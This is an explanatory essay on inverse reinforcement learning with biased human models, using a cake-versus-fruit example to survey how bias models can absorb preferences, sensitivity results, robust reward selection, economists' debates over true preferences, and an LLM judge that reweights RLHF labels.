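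Related work gives the planner slightly more freedom. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) models people as searching a few steps ahead, carrying out part of a plan and then replanning, so an observer can infer a goal even from a failed attempt. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) adds separate mistakes in choosing a goal and in executing each action. Each addition makes the model more realistic but also gives it another way to treat an intended choice as a mistake.

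### Assuming that people are nearly optimal

Shah and colleagues wanted to avoid naming biases, so they assumed only that people plan fairly well. Without that assumption, the rewards they inferred were useless. A nearly ideal planner can't ignore every reward or pursue the opposite of its reward, so the assumption excludes the indifferent and anti-greedy planners. It doesn't exclude the greedy pair, because someone who wants exactly what they do is planning perfectly.

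The cake example shows how the assumption can lead to the wrong reward. Algorithm 2 fits the reward first, holding the planner at its near-optimal starting point, taken here to be b = 0. The preference D then rises to 1, where the predicted share of cake matches the observed 73 per cent. Joint training then has no error to correct, so b stays at 0. The algorithm therefore infers that the fruit-lover with a pull of 2 is a cake-lover with no bias.

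If training runs to completion, the planner learns only the habits that no available reward could have produced, so a richer reward function absorbs more of the person's bias. A designer may still accept this, because mistaking a weakness for a preference did less harm in the earlier calculation than the opposite mistake.

### A limit on the cost of mistakes

"Fairly well" can be given a number. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, ask the designer to declare, for each person k, the most that their behaviour could fall short of the best possible. Call this bound εₖ. The method keeps every reward R for which

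(best attainable value under R) − (value of person k's behaviour under R) ≤ εₖ

for every person. The designer doesn't have to specify any type of mistake, only a limit on what the mistakes cost altogether.

For the person who takes cake on 73 per cent of afternoons, the shortfall is 0.27 × D if they prefer cake and 0.73 × |D| if they prefer fruit. Each bound therefore leaves a range of preferences:

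| Declared bound per afternoon | Preferences that remain possible |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | D from −0.14 to 0.37 |
| 0.27 | D from −0.37 to 1 |
| 0.73 | D from −1 to 2.70 |

Every range includes zero, since no behaviour is a mistake for someone who doesn't care. Kim and colleagues call such rewards degenerate. In the cake example, the designer can infer the direction of the preference from the bound only by also assuming that the person cares which snack they get. If the designer knows that the person favours one snack by at least 0.5, a bound of 0.27 rules out a preference for fruit. To allow for the fruit-lover with D = −1, the designer must raise the bound to 0.73, and then both directions are possible again.

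From the set, Kim and colleagues pick the reward under which people do best compared with a poor baseline, such as acting at random. Here that is the largest D in the range. Any lean towards cake then counts as a liking for cake, so the selection rule puts the bias back into the reward.

The method works best when people make different mistakes. Kim and colleagues proved that enough people with the right variety of behaviour can reveal rewards under which the best policy is optimal or nearly optimal, even if nobody comes close to following that policy. In one simulation, 20 agents crossed a grid with 20 hidden portals, and each agent knew about only one of them. The researchers measured how far the truly optimal route fell short of optimal under the inferred reward. This shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one agent to 0.043 with all 20. With a standard method that assumes noisy optimality,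 it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550.

They also trained a small language model on answers from five simulated demonstrators, each competent with one of five arithmetic tools. The learned scores were higher for a fully correct answer than for a nearly correct one in 70 per cent of comparisons on average, against 32 per cent for the standard method.

These large improvements didn't require a model of anyone's ignorance, but they depend on bounds wide enough to keep the true reward in the set. When the bounds are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them gradually while checking validation performance. In the cake example, tightening leads to the wrong answer. As the bound approaches zero, the only remaining explanation for why a person sometimes takes each snack is that they don't mind which they get.

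### Assuming that mistakes fade

People also make mistakes because they are still finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* gives the example of a film service user who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. If the mistakes shrink with experience, an observer can trust later choices more. The paper works out how much the observer can learn this way under two assumptions.

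The weaker assumption is *no regret*, which means that the person's average loss, compared with always taking the best option, goes to zero over time. The observer can then identify the best option by copying the person's latest choice, but may not learn how the other options compare. Someone who picks thrillers every night may dislike everything else or like all genres equally, and would have no regret in either case.

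The stronger assumption is that the person always chooses by the Boltzmann formula, with a known β, and that their estimates of the rewards converge to the true ones. The person then still sometimes chooses worse options, at rates that depend on how much worse those options are. The observer can infer the rewards from the long-run choice frequencies, up to an added constant, and the average error goes to zero.

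Applied to the cake, this second method returns D = log(0.73/0.27)/β, which is 1 when β is 1. It attributes the whole lean to preference because it assumes that no other influence lasts. That assumption is reasonable for ignorance about films, but a pull towards nearby food needn't fade with practice. The paper leaves the case of people with lasting limitations to future work.

### Simple rewards

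A designer can put the structure in the reward instead of the planner. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) considers people whose goals change over time. If every moment can have its own reward, endless combinations of rewards fit the same behaviour, so the paper looks for the combination that changes least often. Its algorithm works backwards from the end of the record, keeping each reward for as long as it can explain the behaviour before starting another. The paper proves that this gives the fewest possible changes. A second version looks for rewards built from as few underlying features as possible.

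Both versions assume that the person follows a form of the Boltzmann model, so they narrow down the reward for a known planner. Adding an unknown bias changes which explanation is simplest. Suppose someone takes cake 73 per cent of the time when it is on the nearer plate, and 27 per cent of the time after the plates swap positions. Without a bias, their preference for cake must have changed from 1 to −1 at the swap. With a constant pull of 1 towards the nearer plate, a constant preference of 0 explains both rates, so a prior that penalises changes in the reward will favour this explanation.

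In this case the simpler reward is also more believable. But the prior would favor it just as strongly if the person's tastes really had changed that day, and the bias model would then absorb the change.

### How flexible is a bias model?

All these limits raise the question of how to measure capacity. Counting parameters is the obvious way, and Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, in *How Flexible Is That Functional Form?*, show that it can mislead. They measure a theory's *restrictiveness* by generating random behaviour, fitting the theory to it and seeing how badly it does:

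restrictiveness = (average error of the fitted theory) / (average error of a simple baseline)

A score of 0 means the theory can fit anything, and a score of 1 means it fits random behaviour no better than the baseline.

Two theories of how people value gambles were fitted to random behaviour on 25 gambles, each with two possible prizes. The behaviour was random except that a clearly better gamble always had a higher value. A version of prospect theory with three parameters scored only 0.28 for restrictiveness. Disappointment aversion, in which people give extra weight to outcomes worse than they hoped for, has two parameters and scored 0.47. On real choices, prospect theory captured 95 per cent of the predictable variation and disappointment aversion 27 per cent. Some of prospect theory's success is therefore weak evidence about people, because the theory would have fitted most other sensible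 patterns fairly well too. Among theories of how people play unfamiliar games, one with a single parameter and one with two were almost equally restrictive.

The same measure can test a bias model if the tester holds the reward fixed, so that only the bias model can fit the random behaviour. One example is the pull towards nearby cake, with D fixed at 0, squared error, and random log-odds spread evenly between −3 and 3. With no cap, the pull can match any percentage of cake, so its restrictiveness is 0. A cap of 1.5 raises the restrictiveness to about 0.13, and a cap of 0.5 raises it to 0.58, although the model has one parameter in every case.

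Real theories show a similar pattern. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (Einsiedler, 2026) separates what a theory's formula rules out from what economists' usual parameter values rule out. For prospect theory and its rivals, the formulas ruled out little conceivable behaviour, and the usual values ruled out most of the rest. With parameters taken from the earlier literature rather than fitted to the new data, prospect theory kept 66 per cent of its predictive success, and disappointment aversion kept 3 per cent. This suggests that naming a bias may constrain a bias model much less than stating how strong the bias usually is. However, the evidence for usual strengths comes from experiments about money, and Einsiedler found that it worked less well for losses than for gains.

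The score also depends on how the tester measures error. Fudenberg, Gao and You (2026), in *Model Restrictiveness in Functional and Structural Settings*, discuss a version based on correlation, borrowed from a standard measure of capacity in machine learning. As the data grow, every theory with a finite number of parameters scores as fully restrictive under this version, provided that some data could refute it, so even a neural network with a billion weights could get that score. They argue that the tester should choose the kind of error that matters for the application.

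For absorption, the choice of test behaviour matters at least as much. Suppose one shared pull has to explain n tasks with independent random log-odds. Its restrictiveness is (n − 1)/n, which is 0.5 for two tasks and 0.99 for a hundred. A score of 0.99 indicates a very rigid model, yet this same model absorbed almost all of a real preference when the person liked the nearer option in every one of a hundred tasks. That pattern is very rare in random behaviour but common among people who keep their favourite things within reach. If the test behaviour comes from people like that, the shared pull fits every one of them perfectly, and its restrictiveness is 0 for any number of tasks.

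## How much harm does a slightly wrong bias model do?

Every remedy leaves some error in the bias model. In the cake example, a small error does little harm. If the assumed pull towards nearby cake is 0.1 too weak, the inferred preference for cake is 0.1 too high. The helper then serves the wrong snack only to someone who prefers fruit by less than 0.1, so that person loses less than 0.1 units an afternoon.

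Most tasks involve many steps and many unknown rewards, and researchers disagree about whether small errors in a bias model stay small in such tasks. The main results on both sides date from 2017 to 2024. Work from 2026 has mostly extended the results suggesting that small errors stay small.

### Nearly right about the person, wrong about the goal

In their 2017 essay, Steinhardt and Evans describe models that are wrong about what a person can do, knows or plans. If a system wrongly treats an action as available, it may infer that the person didn't take it because they strongly dislike it. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a system that assumes they knew it was closed may infer that they wanted a walk.

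Long plans make the problem worse. Suppose one model of the person who does 99 days of boring work for a goal on day 100 assumes that they enjoy boring work. With invented figures, it assigns a probability of 0.99 to each working day and 0.01 to the last day, so the whole record has a probability of 0.99⁹⁹ × 0.01, or 0.0037. A second model has the right goal and predicts the last day with certainty, but it underestimates the person's diligence and assigns each working day only 0.94, for a total of 0.94⁹⁹, or 0.0022. The wrong goal is then 1.7 times as likely as the right one, and about 190 times as likely after ten such projects.

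Steinhardt and Evans argue that the details of the work may not reveal its purpose. They cite language modelling, where models built on grammatical structure had predicted text less well than models that ignored it. They suggest giving more weight to the predictions most closely tied to the reward, such as the one for day 100.

### What a Boltzmann model tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a definition of robustness. Let f be the planner that the system assumes and g the one that really produced the behaviour. With unlimited data, the system finds a reward R₁ that explains the behaviour of a person whose true reward is R₂. The assumed planner is robust to the error if, for every pair of rewards,

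f(R₁) = g(R₂) implies that R₁ and R₂ are equivalent

The definition also requires that f can produce every policy that g can, and that f leads to a reward equivalent to the true one when f is correct. "Equivalent" can mean that two rewards have the same best policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order.

Suppose someone values cake at 2, fruit at 1 and nuts at 0, and the system assumes Boltzmann choices with β = 1:

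| How often they take cake, fruit and nuts | Inferred values | What the system gets right |
|---|---|---|
| 67%, 24%, 9% | 2, 1, 0 | Everything |
| 54%, 30%, 16% | 1.2, 0.6, 0 | The ranking of all policies (β is really 0.6) |
| 60%, 10%, 30% | 0.7, −1.1, 0 | Only that cake is best |
| 40%, 45%, 15% | 1.0, 1.1, 0 | Only that nuts are worst |

Skalse and Abate prove that the Boltzmann model is guaranteed to find the best policies if and only if the person takes every action at least occasionally and the best ones most often. It gets the full ranking right only if its sole error is in β. The ranking matters when the best option runs out, because a helper that relied on the third row would serve nuts instead of fruit. A model that assumes perfect optimality tolerates no error.

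Under many biases, the best action is still the most common one, so the first condition is fairly easy to meet. It fails for the fruit-lover who usually gives in to nearby cake, and a bias model is needed most in cases like this.

### A discount factor that is almost right

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) concludes that very mild errors in the model can cause very large errors in the learned reward. It measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when they rank policies the same way, to 1, when they rank them in opposite order. However small the error in the discount factor, the distance between the learned reward and the true one can't be guaranteed to be below 0.5. In 2023, Skalse and Abate had expected that an almost correct discount factor would lead to almost the right policies.

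Reward shaping explains why. Suppose a person's discount factor is 0.95, while the system assumes 0.96 and also plans with it. Adding 0.95Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the person's reward doesn't change their behaviour, whatever Φ is. Let Φ be 1,000 at the office and 0 everywhere else. For a system that plans with 0.96, the added terms no longer cancel, and every step that ends at the office gains an extra reward of

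(0.95 − 0.96) × 1,000 = −10

If Φ is −1,000 at the office, the extra reward is +10. Two people with these rewards would behave identically, so the system would infer the same reward for both. But under its own discount factor, it should keep one of them away from the office and send the other there, so it must be badly wrong about at least one of them. A much smaller error in the discount factor would have the same effect if Φ were larger.

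Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for small errors about how the world works. They also show that no continuous planner is safe against small changes in behaviour. Someone who prefers cake by 0.01 takes cake 50.25 per cent of the time, and someone who prefers fruit by 0.01 takes cake 49.75 per cent of the time. Their measure does not depend on the size of a reward, so these nearly identical people count as opposites. As they acknowledge, the second proof depends on people who hardly care either way. A helper that confused the two would lose only 0.01 units an afternoon.

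### A bound on the error

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) agree in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a tiny error can ruin the inference. In their example, someone picks a number between 0 and 1, and a reward parameter θ determines whether they like low numbers (θ near 0) or high ones (θ near 1). The person follows the assumed Boltzmann model, except that if θ is below 0.001, they are about a billion times as likely as the model predicts to pick a number from one tiny interval. The interval can be so narrow that their overall behaviour hardly changes. If it surrounds 0.9, and 0.9 is the only recorded choice, inference with the assumed model gives a high θ, while inference with the correct model gives a θ below 0.001.

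Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, because the bias has to fall exactly on the recorded choices and spare the numbers next to them. They prove that under two conditions the error has a limit. Let θ* be the true reward parameters, θ̃ the inferred ones, π* the person's real policy and π̃ the assumed one. Then

average of ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × average of KL(π* ‖ π̃)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the assumed probabilities match the real ones and grows as they diverge. The average on the left is over the data sets the person might produce, and the average on the right is over the situations the person encounters.

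The conditions are:

- Exactly one reward fits the person's behaviour best under the correct planner.
- The logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against the reward parameters, curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. This must hold for both the real and the assumed policy.

The second condition roughly means that making an option more rewarding can't first raise its popularity and then lower it. A student who writes more as a paper becomes more important, but freezes when it matters too much, would violate the condition. The same amount of writing could then mean that the paper matters either moderately or enormously.

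The cake example satisfies both conditions if the pull is fixed and the log-odds stay between −3 and 3, which makes c about 0.045. Suppose the assumed pull is 0.5 too weak. The model, given the true preference, then predicts cake on 62 per cent of afternoons instead of 73. The divergence is 0.026, so the bound limits the error in D to about 1.1, while the actual error is 0.5.

Although Hong and colleagues call the bound linear, it is linear in the squared error, so halving the guaranteed error takes a quarter of the divergence. It can also be very loose. For a person who is more short-sighted than the model assumes, they prove that the divergence is at most

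2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*))

where γ̃ is the assumed discount factor and γ* the real one. With five actions, a largest reward of 1 and discount factors near 0.95, the two would have to agree to within about 0.0000025 to bring this limit down to 0.01.

The bound also compares the two policies *at the true reward*. Suppose a cake-lover has no bias, but the system has absorbed the preference for cake into its bias model, learning D = −1 and a pull of 2. With its own inferred reward, its predictions are perfect. With the true reward, its planner would predict cake 95 per cent of the time, and the divergence is 0.27. A developer who doesn't know the true reward sees only the perfect predictions and can't calculate the divergence used in the bound.

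### Gridworlds and Lunar Lander

In simulations, errors stayed smaller than these formulas allow. Hong and colleagues built three small grids with lava, a distant goal whose value had to be inferred, and a nearer stopping point worth 1. Some simulated people underestimated how often moves go astray, and others were short-sighted. In both cases, small differences in policy led to small errors in the inferred value. The same pattern held in a version of Lunar Lander where the position of the landing pad had to be inferred, both for simulated pilots with false beliefs about thrust and for pilots who were still learning.

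The researchers then collected flights from ten people and trained a network to imitate them. These players tended to allow too little for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers started with a near-optimal model and mixed in more and more of the imitated human policy. As the model came closer to how the players flew, the inferred position of the pad became more accurate, with no sudden failures.

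This evidence is encouraging, but the test was easy in two respects. Only one number was unknown, which leaves little room for a wrong reward to fit the behaviour. The model also moved straight towards the right answer, while a designer who adds a bias to a model doesn't know whether it is the right one. Hong and colleagues warn that anyone who relies on the bound when its conditions fail could get a catastrophically wrong reward without knowing it.

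### Why both sides can be right

The pessimistic theorems cover every possible reward, but Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward fits best, which rules out the example of the two people with different feelings about the office. They also limit the size of rewards. If Φ could never exceed 10, a discount factor wrong by 0.01 would change the reward for a step by at most 0.1.

The two sides also measure different things. Hong and colleagues treat preferences of 0.01 and −0.01 as almost the same, while Skalse and Abate treat them as opposites. The first measure suits someone who wants to know how much harm a mistake does in a familiar task. The second is safer if the stakes might later grow, because a helper that has the direction of a preference wrong will then do real damage. Neither side guarantees that a nearly correct reward will work in a new environment, and Hong and colleagues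 note that some environments amplify small errors.

A designer can therefore make small errors less dangerous by restricting the rewards the system may infer. Skalse and Abate say that assumptions about the person's true reward are not enough to avoid their result on discount factors, because for every reward, a very different reward produces the same behaviour. To help, the restriction must exclude that second reward and keep the true one.

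Two more papers give optimistic results. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studies systems that learn from comparisons while misjudging the hidden state of the world. The resulting error in the reward shrinks roughly with the square root of the misjudgement, the same rate as in the bound by Hong and colleagues, and the proof relies on a similar curvature condition. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a person whose behaviour fits a reward close to their true one. It proves that the learned reward then works in new environments about as well as that nearby reward would. This covers a pull of 0.1 towards cake, which is equivalent to liking cake 0.1 more. The result is of little use for the fruit-lover with a pull of 2, because their behaviour fits a reward with the opposite sign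 to their true one.

### Biased people can be more informative

A correct bias model is more valuable than one might expect. Chan and colleagues measured the *mutual information* between behaviour and reward, which is how much uncertainty about the reward disappears once the observer knows the behaviour. Their driving simulation had four possible rewards, so the initial uncertainty was log 4, or 1.39. Watching a driver who planned seven steps ahead reduced it by 0.004. Watching one who planned three steps ahead reduced it by 0.70, about half, because the short-sighted driver's behaviour depended more on the reward.

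They also tested eight kinds of irrationality in 20 random environments with 64 possible rewards each. Seven of the eight had at least one setting that revealed more about the reward than perfect rationality did. The exception was a bias that distorts the size of gains and losses. They also proved that in some tasks rational behaviour reveals nothing about the reward, while a certain irrational policy reveals it completely.

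These gains require the observer to know roughly what the bias is, since treating the same people as merely noisy could be worse than making no inference at all. But when a short-sighted person stopped planning after a few steps, an observer who wrongly assumed that they discounted the future too steeply still did better than one who assumed noise. These simulations suggest that designers should identify the type of bias before measuring its exact strength, at least if the bias doesn't change from task to task.

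### Choosing when several rewards remain

A careful system may end up with a set of possible rewards instead of a single one, for example because the designer has limited how costly the person's mistakes can be. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, observe that most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward from the set and act as if it were the true one. They propose choosing the option x whose worst possible loss is smallest:

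minimise over x: max over R in the set of loss(R, x)

The *uninformativeness* of the data for that purpose is the smallest worst-case loss that any option can achieve. If it is too large, the system needs more data or must accept a weaker guarantee.

Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, estimates how much more a person values one policy than another. It searches the set of rewards for the largest value of this difference, M, and the smallest, m. In each search, it alternates between adjusting the reward and increasing the penalty for contradicting the data. It returns the midpoint, (M + m)/2, with a guaranteed error of at most (M − m)/2. Lazzati and Metelli prove that the data and computation Rob-ReL needs grow only polynomially with the size of the problem, if some reward satisfies all the constraints with room to spare.

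In a small example, a simulated person called Alice values a ball, a square and a triangle on a three-lane road. She prefers always steering right to always steering left by 0.39. From one demonstration and five comparisons, Rob-ReL found that this difference lay between −0.62 and 1.02. It returned an estimate of 0.20, with a guaranteed error of at most 0.82, while an arbitrary choice from the range could have been wrong by up to 1.64. The estimate was off by 0.19, but the range includes zero, so the data did not establish which policy Alice preferred.

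### The price of caution

Caution costs most when the set contains a reward and its opposite. Suppose the system has narrowed the person down to the cake-lover with no bias and the fruit-lover with a pull of 2. The midpoint between preferences of 1 and −1 is 0, which is wrong for both. If the system serves cake on a fixed share of afternoons, the person's average gain or loss, compared with choosing for themselves, is:

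| Afternoons with cake | Cake-lover | Fruit-lover |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | +0.27 | −0.27 |
| 73% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | −0.23 | +0.23 |
| 0% | −0.73 | +0.73 |

If the loss is regret, the rule serves cake on half of all afternoons, which leaves the cake-lover worse off than with no helper. If the helper must never leave the person worse off, it has to serve cake on 73 per cent of afternoons, as the person already does. The same holds in any task, because any gain under one reward is an equal loss under the opposite one. A helper that must avoid harm under both rewards can therefore only imitate the person, which removes the benefit that justified inferring a reward.

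The helper can get around this problem by relying on probabilities, but those have to come from the designer's prior. If it is 80 per cent confident that the person is the cake-lover, always serving cake gains 0.16 units an afternoon on average, though the fruit-lover still loses 0.27.

It could also ask the person which they prefer. An honest answer would let it gain 0.27 for the cake-lover or 0.73 for the fruit-lover, so its guaranteed gain rises from 0 to 0.27. But if the fruit-lover answers with the cake in front of them, the pull may affect the answer too.

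## Who decides which part of behaviour is a bias?

Saying that nearby cake distorts the fruit-lover's answer assumes that their real preference is the one they would express with no cake in sight. Someone else might hold that people appreciate food properly only when it is in front of them, in which case the same person really prefers cake and underrates it from a distance. Absorption is an error only if there is a right answer about what the person wants, and we can't tell from behaviour which view gives that answer.

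### Assumptions that people share

People often agree about whether someone has made a mistake. Most conclude, for example, that the late student wanted to submit on time. But the theorem that any reward fits any behaviour also applies to human observers. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore argue that people must share normative assumptions that they did not learn from observing behaviour.

These assumptions can be simple. An observer may remember underestimating a piece of work and suppose that the student is similar. The normative assumption is then that other people resemble the observer. Agreement doesn't make such an assumption true, because people who share a false one will agree just as readily.

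People's agreement about how to explain behaviour also has limits. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Other research found that people's accounts of their own values changed with the order of the questions, and that people are partly blind to their own biases. The way a person divides someone's behaviour into goals and mistakes therefore also reflects the person making the division, including their culture and how they were asked.

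Experts disagree too, as a famous pair of choices known as the Allais paradox shows. The economists Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe this version:

| | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Situation 1 | $500,000 for certain | 10% chance of $2.5 million, 89% chance of $500,000, 1% chance of nothing |
| Situation 2 | 11% chance of $500,000 | 10% chance of $2.5 million |

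Many people take the certain $500,000 in the first situation and the chance of $2.5 million in the second. Let u be the value of a prize, with u(nothing) = 0. In expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, the first choice implies

0.11 × u($500,000) > 0.10 × u($2.5 million)

and the second implies the reverse. A system with this theory as its ideal planner must treat at least one choice as a mistake, but the theory doesn't say which. Leonard Savage, who developed the theory's axioms, first made the common pair of choices himself and then decided that the axioms were right. Other theories of rational choice defend the pair. When two psychologists put the paradox to people, they disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

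Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate one possible normative assumption with Alice, who is playing poker with Bob and may want either to win or to flatter him. An observer can tell which from her source code, but only by trusting the labels in it. Armstrong and Mindermann add that in practice we could tell by watching her play when she knows Bob's hand. But this inference already assumes that she wants the same thing on both occasions and pursues it sensibly.

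What we conclude from the cake example depends heavily on which part of the calculation we label a bias. Suppose a scan revealed that a person's brain adds 2 to the score of whatever food is nearest before the person chooses. The scan would not show whether the 2 is a bias or part of the pleasure the person expects.

### Setting choices aside

Economists face the same question when they judge whether a policy makes people better off. They traditionally took people's choices as the guide, but this is difficult when a person's choices conflict. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose a method that doesn't require guessing at hidden goals. They describe a choice situation as a pair (X, d), where X is the set of options and d is anything else that may affect the choice but that a planner considers irrelevant, such as which option comes first on a list. Roughly, x is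 *unambiguously* better than y if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever d is. Where choices conflict, the planner accepts that it is unclear which option is better.

Before applying this test, the planner may set aside situations in which the person misunderstood the options. Bernheim and Rangel give the example of American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left. The visitors know that traffic comes from the right but aren't attending to it, so the planner looks instead at what they do when they notice the cars. This framework defines a mistake as a choice in a suspect situation that the person's choices in other situations contradict.

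Taken literally, the test is inconclusive for a Boltzmann-rational person, who chooses every option occasionally. Suppose we relax "never chooses" to "chooses less than half the time". A cake-lover with no bias takes cake 73 per cent of the time wherever it is, so cake counts as unambiguously better. A fruit-lover with a pull of 2 takes cake 73 per cent of the time when it is nearer and 5 per cent when the fruit is nearer, so the test is inconclusive. This happens whenever the pull is stronger than the preference, which is when a helper most needs to know about the bias. The planner can't exclude the choices made in either arrangement as misunderstandings, because the person can see what is on both plates.

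Letting the person choose which of their choices should count doesn't settle the matter either. If they want fruit when ordering a day ahead and cake in the moment, any decision about which choice has priority is also made ahead of time, so it can't show that people judge better in advance. Bernheim and Rangel point out that appealing to a further choice about that decision would start an endless regress.

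### Is there a true preference to find?

Infante and colleagues question whether a true preference has to exist. They criticise economists who treat a person as an "inner rational agent" with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that causes errors. A bias model divides a person in a similar way, with the reward function representing the inner agent's preferences and the biases representing the shell.

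In one of their examples, an experiment with coffee mugs, students who chose between a mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who were given the mug and could sell it back valued it at $7.12, although both groups could leave with the same things. The difference looks irrational, but we can't tell from it whether the first figure is too low or the second too high.

In another experiment, workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. Whatever time of day the snack would arrive, they were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier, than if they chose just after lunch. This is a problem for measuring a preference by having the person order tomorrow's snack today. Ordering ahead removes the influence of food being immediately available, but the person's hunger when ordering can still affect the choice.

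Economists who defend the idea of true preferences often define them as what a person would choose with perfect information, attention, reasoning and self-control. Infante and colleagues imagine SuperReasoner, who has all of these but otherwise shares the feelings of an ordinary man called Joe. In a cafeteria, Joe tends to choose whichever food is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner knows everything about the health effects of fruit and the pleasure of cake, but this knowledge may not determine how to weigh one against the other. If it doesn't, he makes no error by following his inclination, so his choice may also depend on the display.

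The argument shows that perfect reasoning need not produce a single ranking, though people may still have some stable preferences. If it is right about Joe, his preference for cake might be 1 in one setting and −1 in another, with no bias in either. A system that allowed him only one preference would have to attribute the difference to a bias he doesn't have. Sugden goes further in *How Hayekian is Sunstein's behavioral economics*, arguing that empirical methods cannot retrieve true preferences of this kind.

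Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above*, replies that correcting preferences makes sense even without an inner agent. The correction can rest on structural rationality, meaning whether a person's attitudes fit together, rather than on an imagined process of perfect reasoning. This answers the charge of bad psychology. But checking for consistency would show only that the mug owners' two valuations conflict, and a helper would still need a reason to prefer one.

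### Mistakes about facts

Many mistakes are easy to identify without any theory of true preferences. Infante and colleagues accept that people make a mistake when they pay more than they need to for the same energy, because anyone can rank the tariffs by price.

Bernheim extends the point in a later article, even though he too regards true preferences as fictions and suspects that people often weigh things up only when they have to choose. He describes Norma, who likes bananas best, then apples, then pears. A red box contains apples and a yellow one contains pears, but Norma picks the yellow box because she misremembers it as containing bananas. Her mistake is about what the boxes contain and doesn't cast doubt on her ranking of the fruit. An observer can confirm this by opening the boxes and letting her choose again.

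The late student made the same kind of error, because the two-week estimate was false regardless of what the student wanted. An observer can learn more about the student's goal by giving them an accurate estimate for the next paper and seeing when they start.

The pull towards nearby cake is different, since the person may know exactly what eating each snack is like. Bernheim denies that economic research has ever shown that people like some things "too much", and he regards such claims as differences of opinion about what makes a good life. On this view, overconfidence is a mistake because it involves a false belief about what will happen. A naive hyperbolic discounter makes the same kind of mistake about what they will do tomorrow, but a sophisticated one, who correctly predicts giving in to temptation, does not.

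In some cases, there is a right answer about what counts as a bias, and a learned bias model that absorbs part of the reward is factually wrong. In other cases, a designer has to decide what counts as a bias before anyone can say whether the model has absorbed part of the reward.

### A language model as the judge

Horter and colleagues hand part of this decision to a language model. In their version of RLHF, the model reads a prompt, two possible answers and the annotator's choice, and estimates the probability q that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. The assumed reliability for that comparison becomes

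β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − q)))

where θ is a threshold and k controls how sharply β falls around it. With the values from their larger experiment, k = 30 and θ = 0.4, the formula is nearly a switch. β is 0.998 when q is 0.2, 0.5 when q is 0.4, and 0.0025 when q is 0.6.

The experiment used simulated annotators. The researchers took test questions covering 29 biases and paired an unbiased answer to each with a biased one. In the main test, the labels favoured the biased answer three times for every time they favoured the unbiased one. A reward model learned from these labels, and a language model then trained on its scores. This is how often the trained model gave the unbiased answer:

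| Biased labels for each unbiased one | β fixed at 1 | β adjusted by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Before any of this training, the model gave the unbiased answer 42.4 per cent of the time, so the adjustment did more than limit the damage from bad labels. It didn't significantly change the model's score on a separate test of truthfulness.

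The improvement depended on how accurate the judge was. Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the types for which the judge tended to rate the less biased answer as more biased, and reversed its scores for those types. After this correction, the judge identified the more biased answer in 82 per cent of pairs. For the 21 biases on which it was more than 85 per cent accurate, the adjustment raised the share of unbiased answers by over 80 percentage points. For the four on which it was less than 55 per cent accurate, the gain was at most one percentage point.

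The judge also has to look at what the annotator chose. In a smaller experiment, Horter and colleagues based β only on whether the question was likely to provoke a bias. The trained model then gave the unbiased answer 9.4 per cent of the time, about the same as with a fixed β, compared with 54.6 per cent when β depended on the chosen answer. This is probably because lowering β equally for everyone who answers a question leaves the biased answers in the majority. Bernheim and Rangel set aside a whole situation, whatever the person chose in it, whereas this method gives different weights to two annotators who answer the same question differently under the same conditions.

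### How the judge could discard a sincere preference

The smaller experiment includes the sunk cost fallacy, continuing with something only because one has already paid for it. Suppose annotators compare two replies to someone who no longer enjoys an evening course, one advising them to drop it and the other to finish it. Three in four annotators prefer the advice to drop it. The rest prefer the advice to finish, and they sincerely value finishing what one has started.

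That annotator makes the same choice as someone who has fallen for the fallacy, so the judge may well flag the choice as possibly biased. Suppose it assigns a q of 0.6 to "finish" choices and 0.4 to "drop" choices. With β fixed at 1, the reward that best fits the four choices puts "drop" ahead by log 3, or about 1.1, which reflects a real division of opinion. With the adjusted values of β, the best-fitting gap is about 14, because the bias model has absorbed the minority view and almost removed it from the reward.

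Majority support would not protect the view either. At these settings, one choice of "drop" outweighs about 200 choices of "finish" in deciding which reply gets the higher reward. A judge that is only 60 per cent confident of a bias can therefore overrule nearly everybody. That is useful when the majority is wrong about a fact, but harmful when the judge mistakes what the majority wants for a fallacy. Christiano observed that the model of mistakes determines which behaviour a system keeps, and here the language model's judgements on individual comparisons serve as that model.

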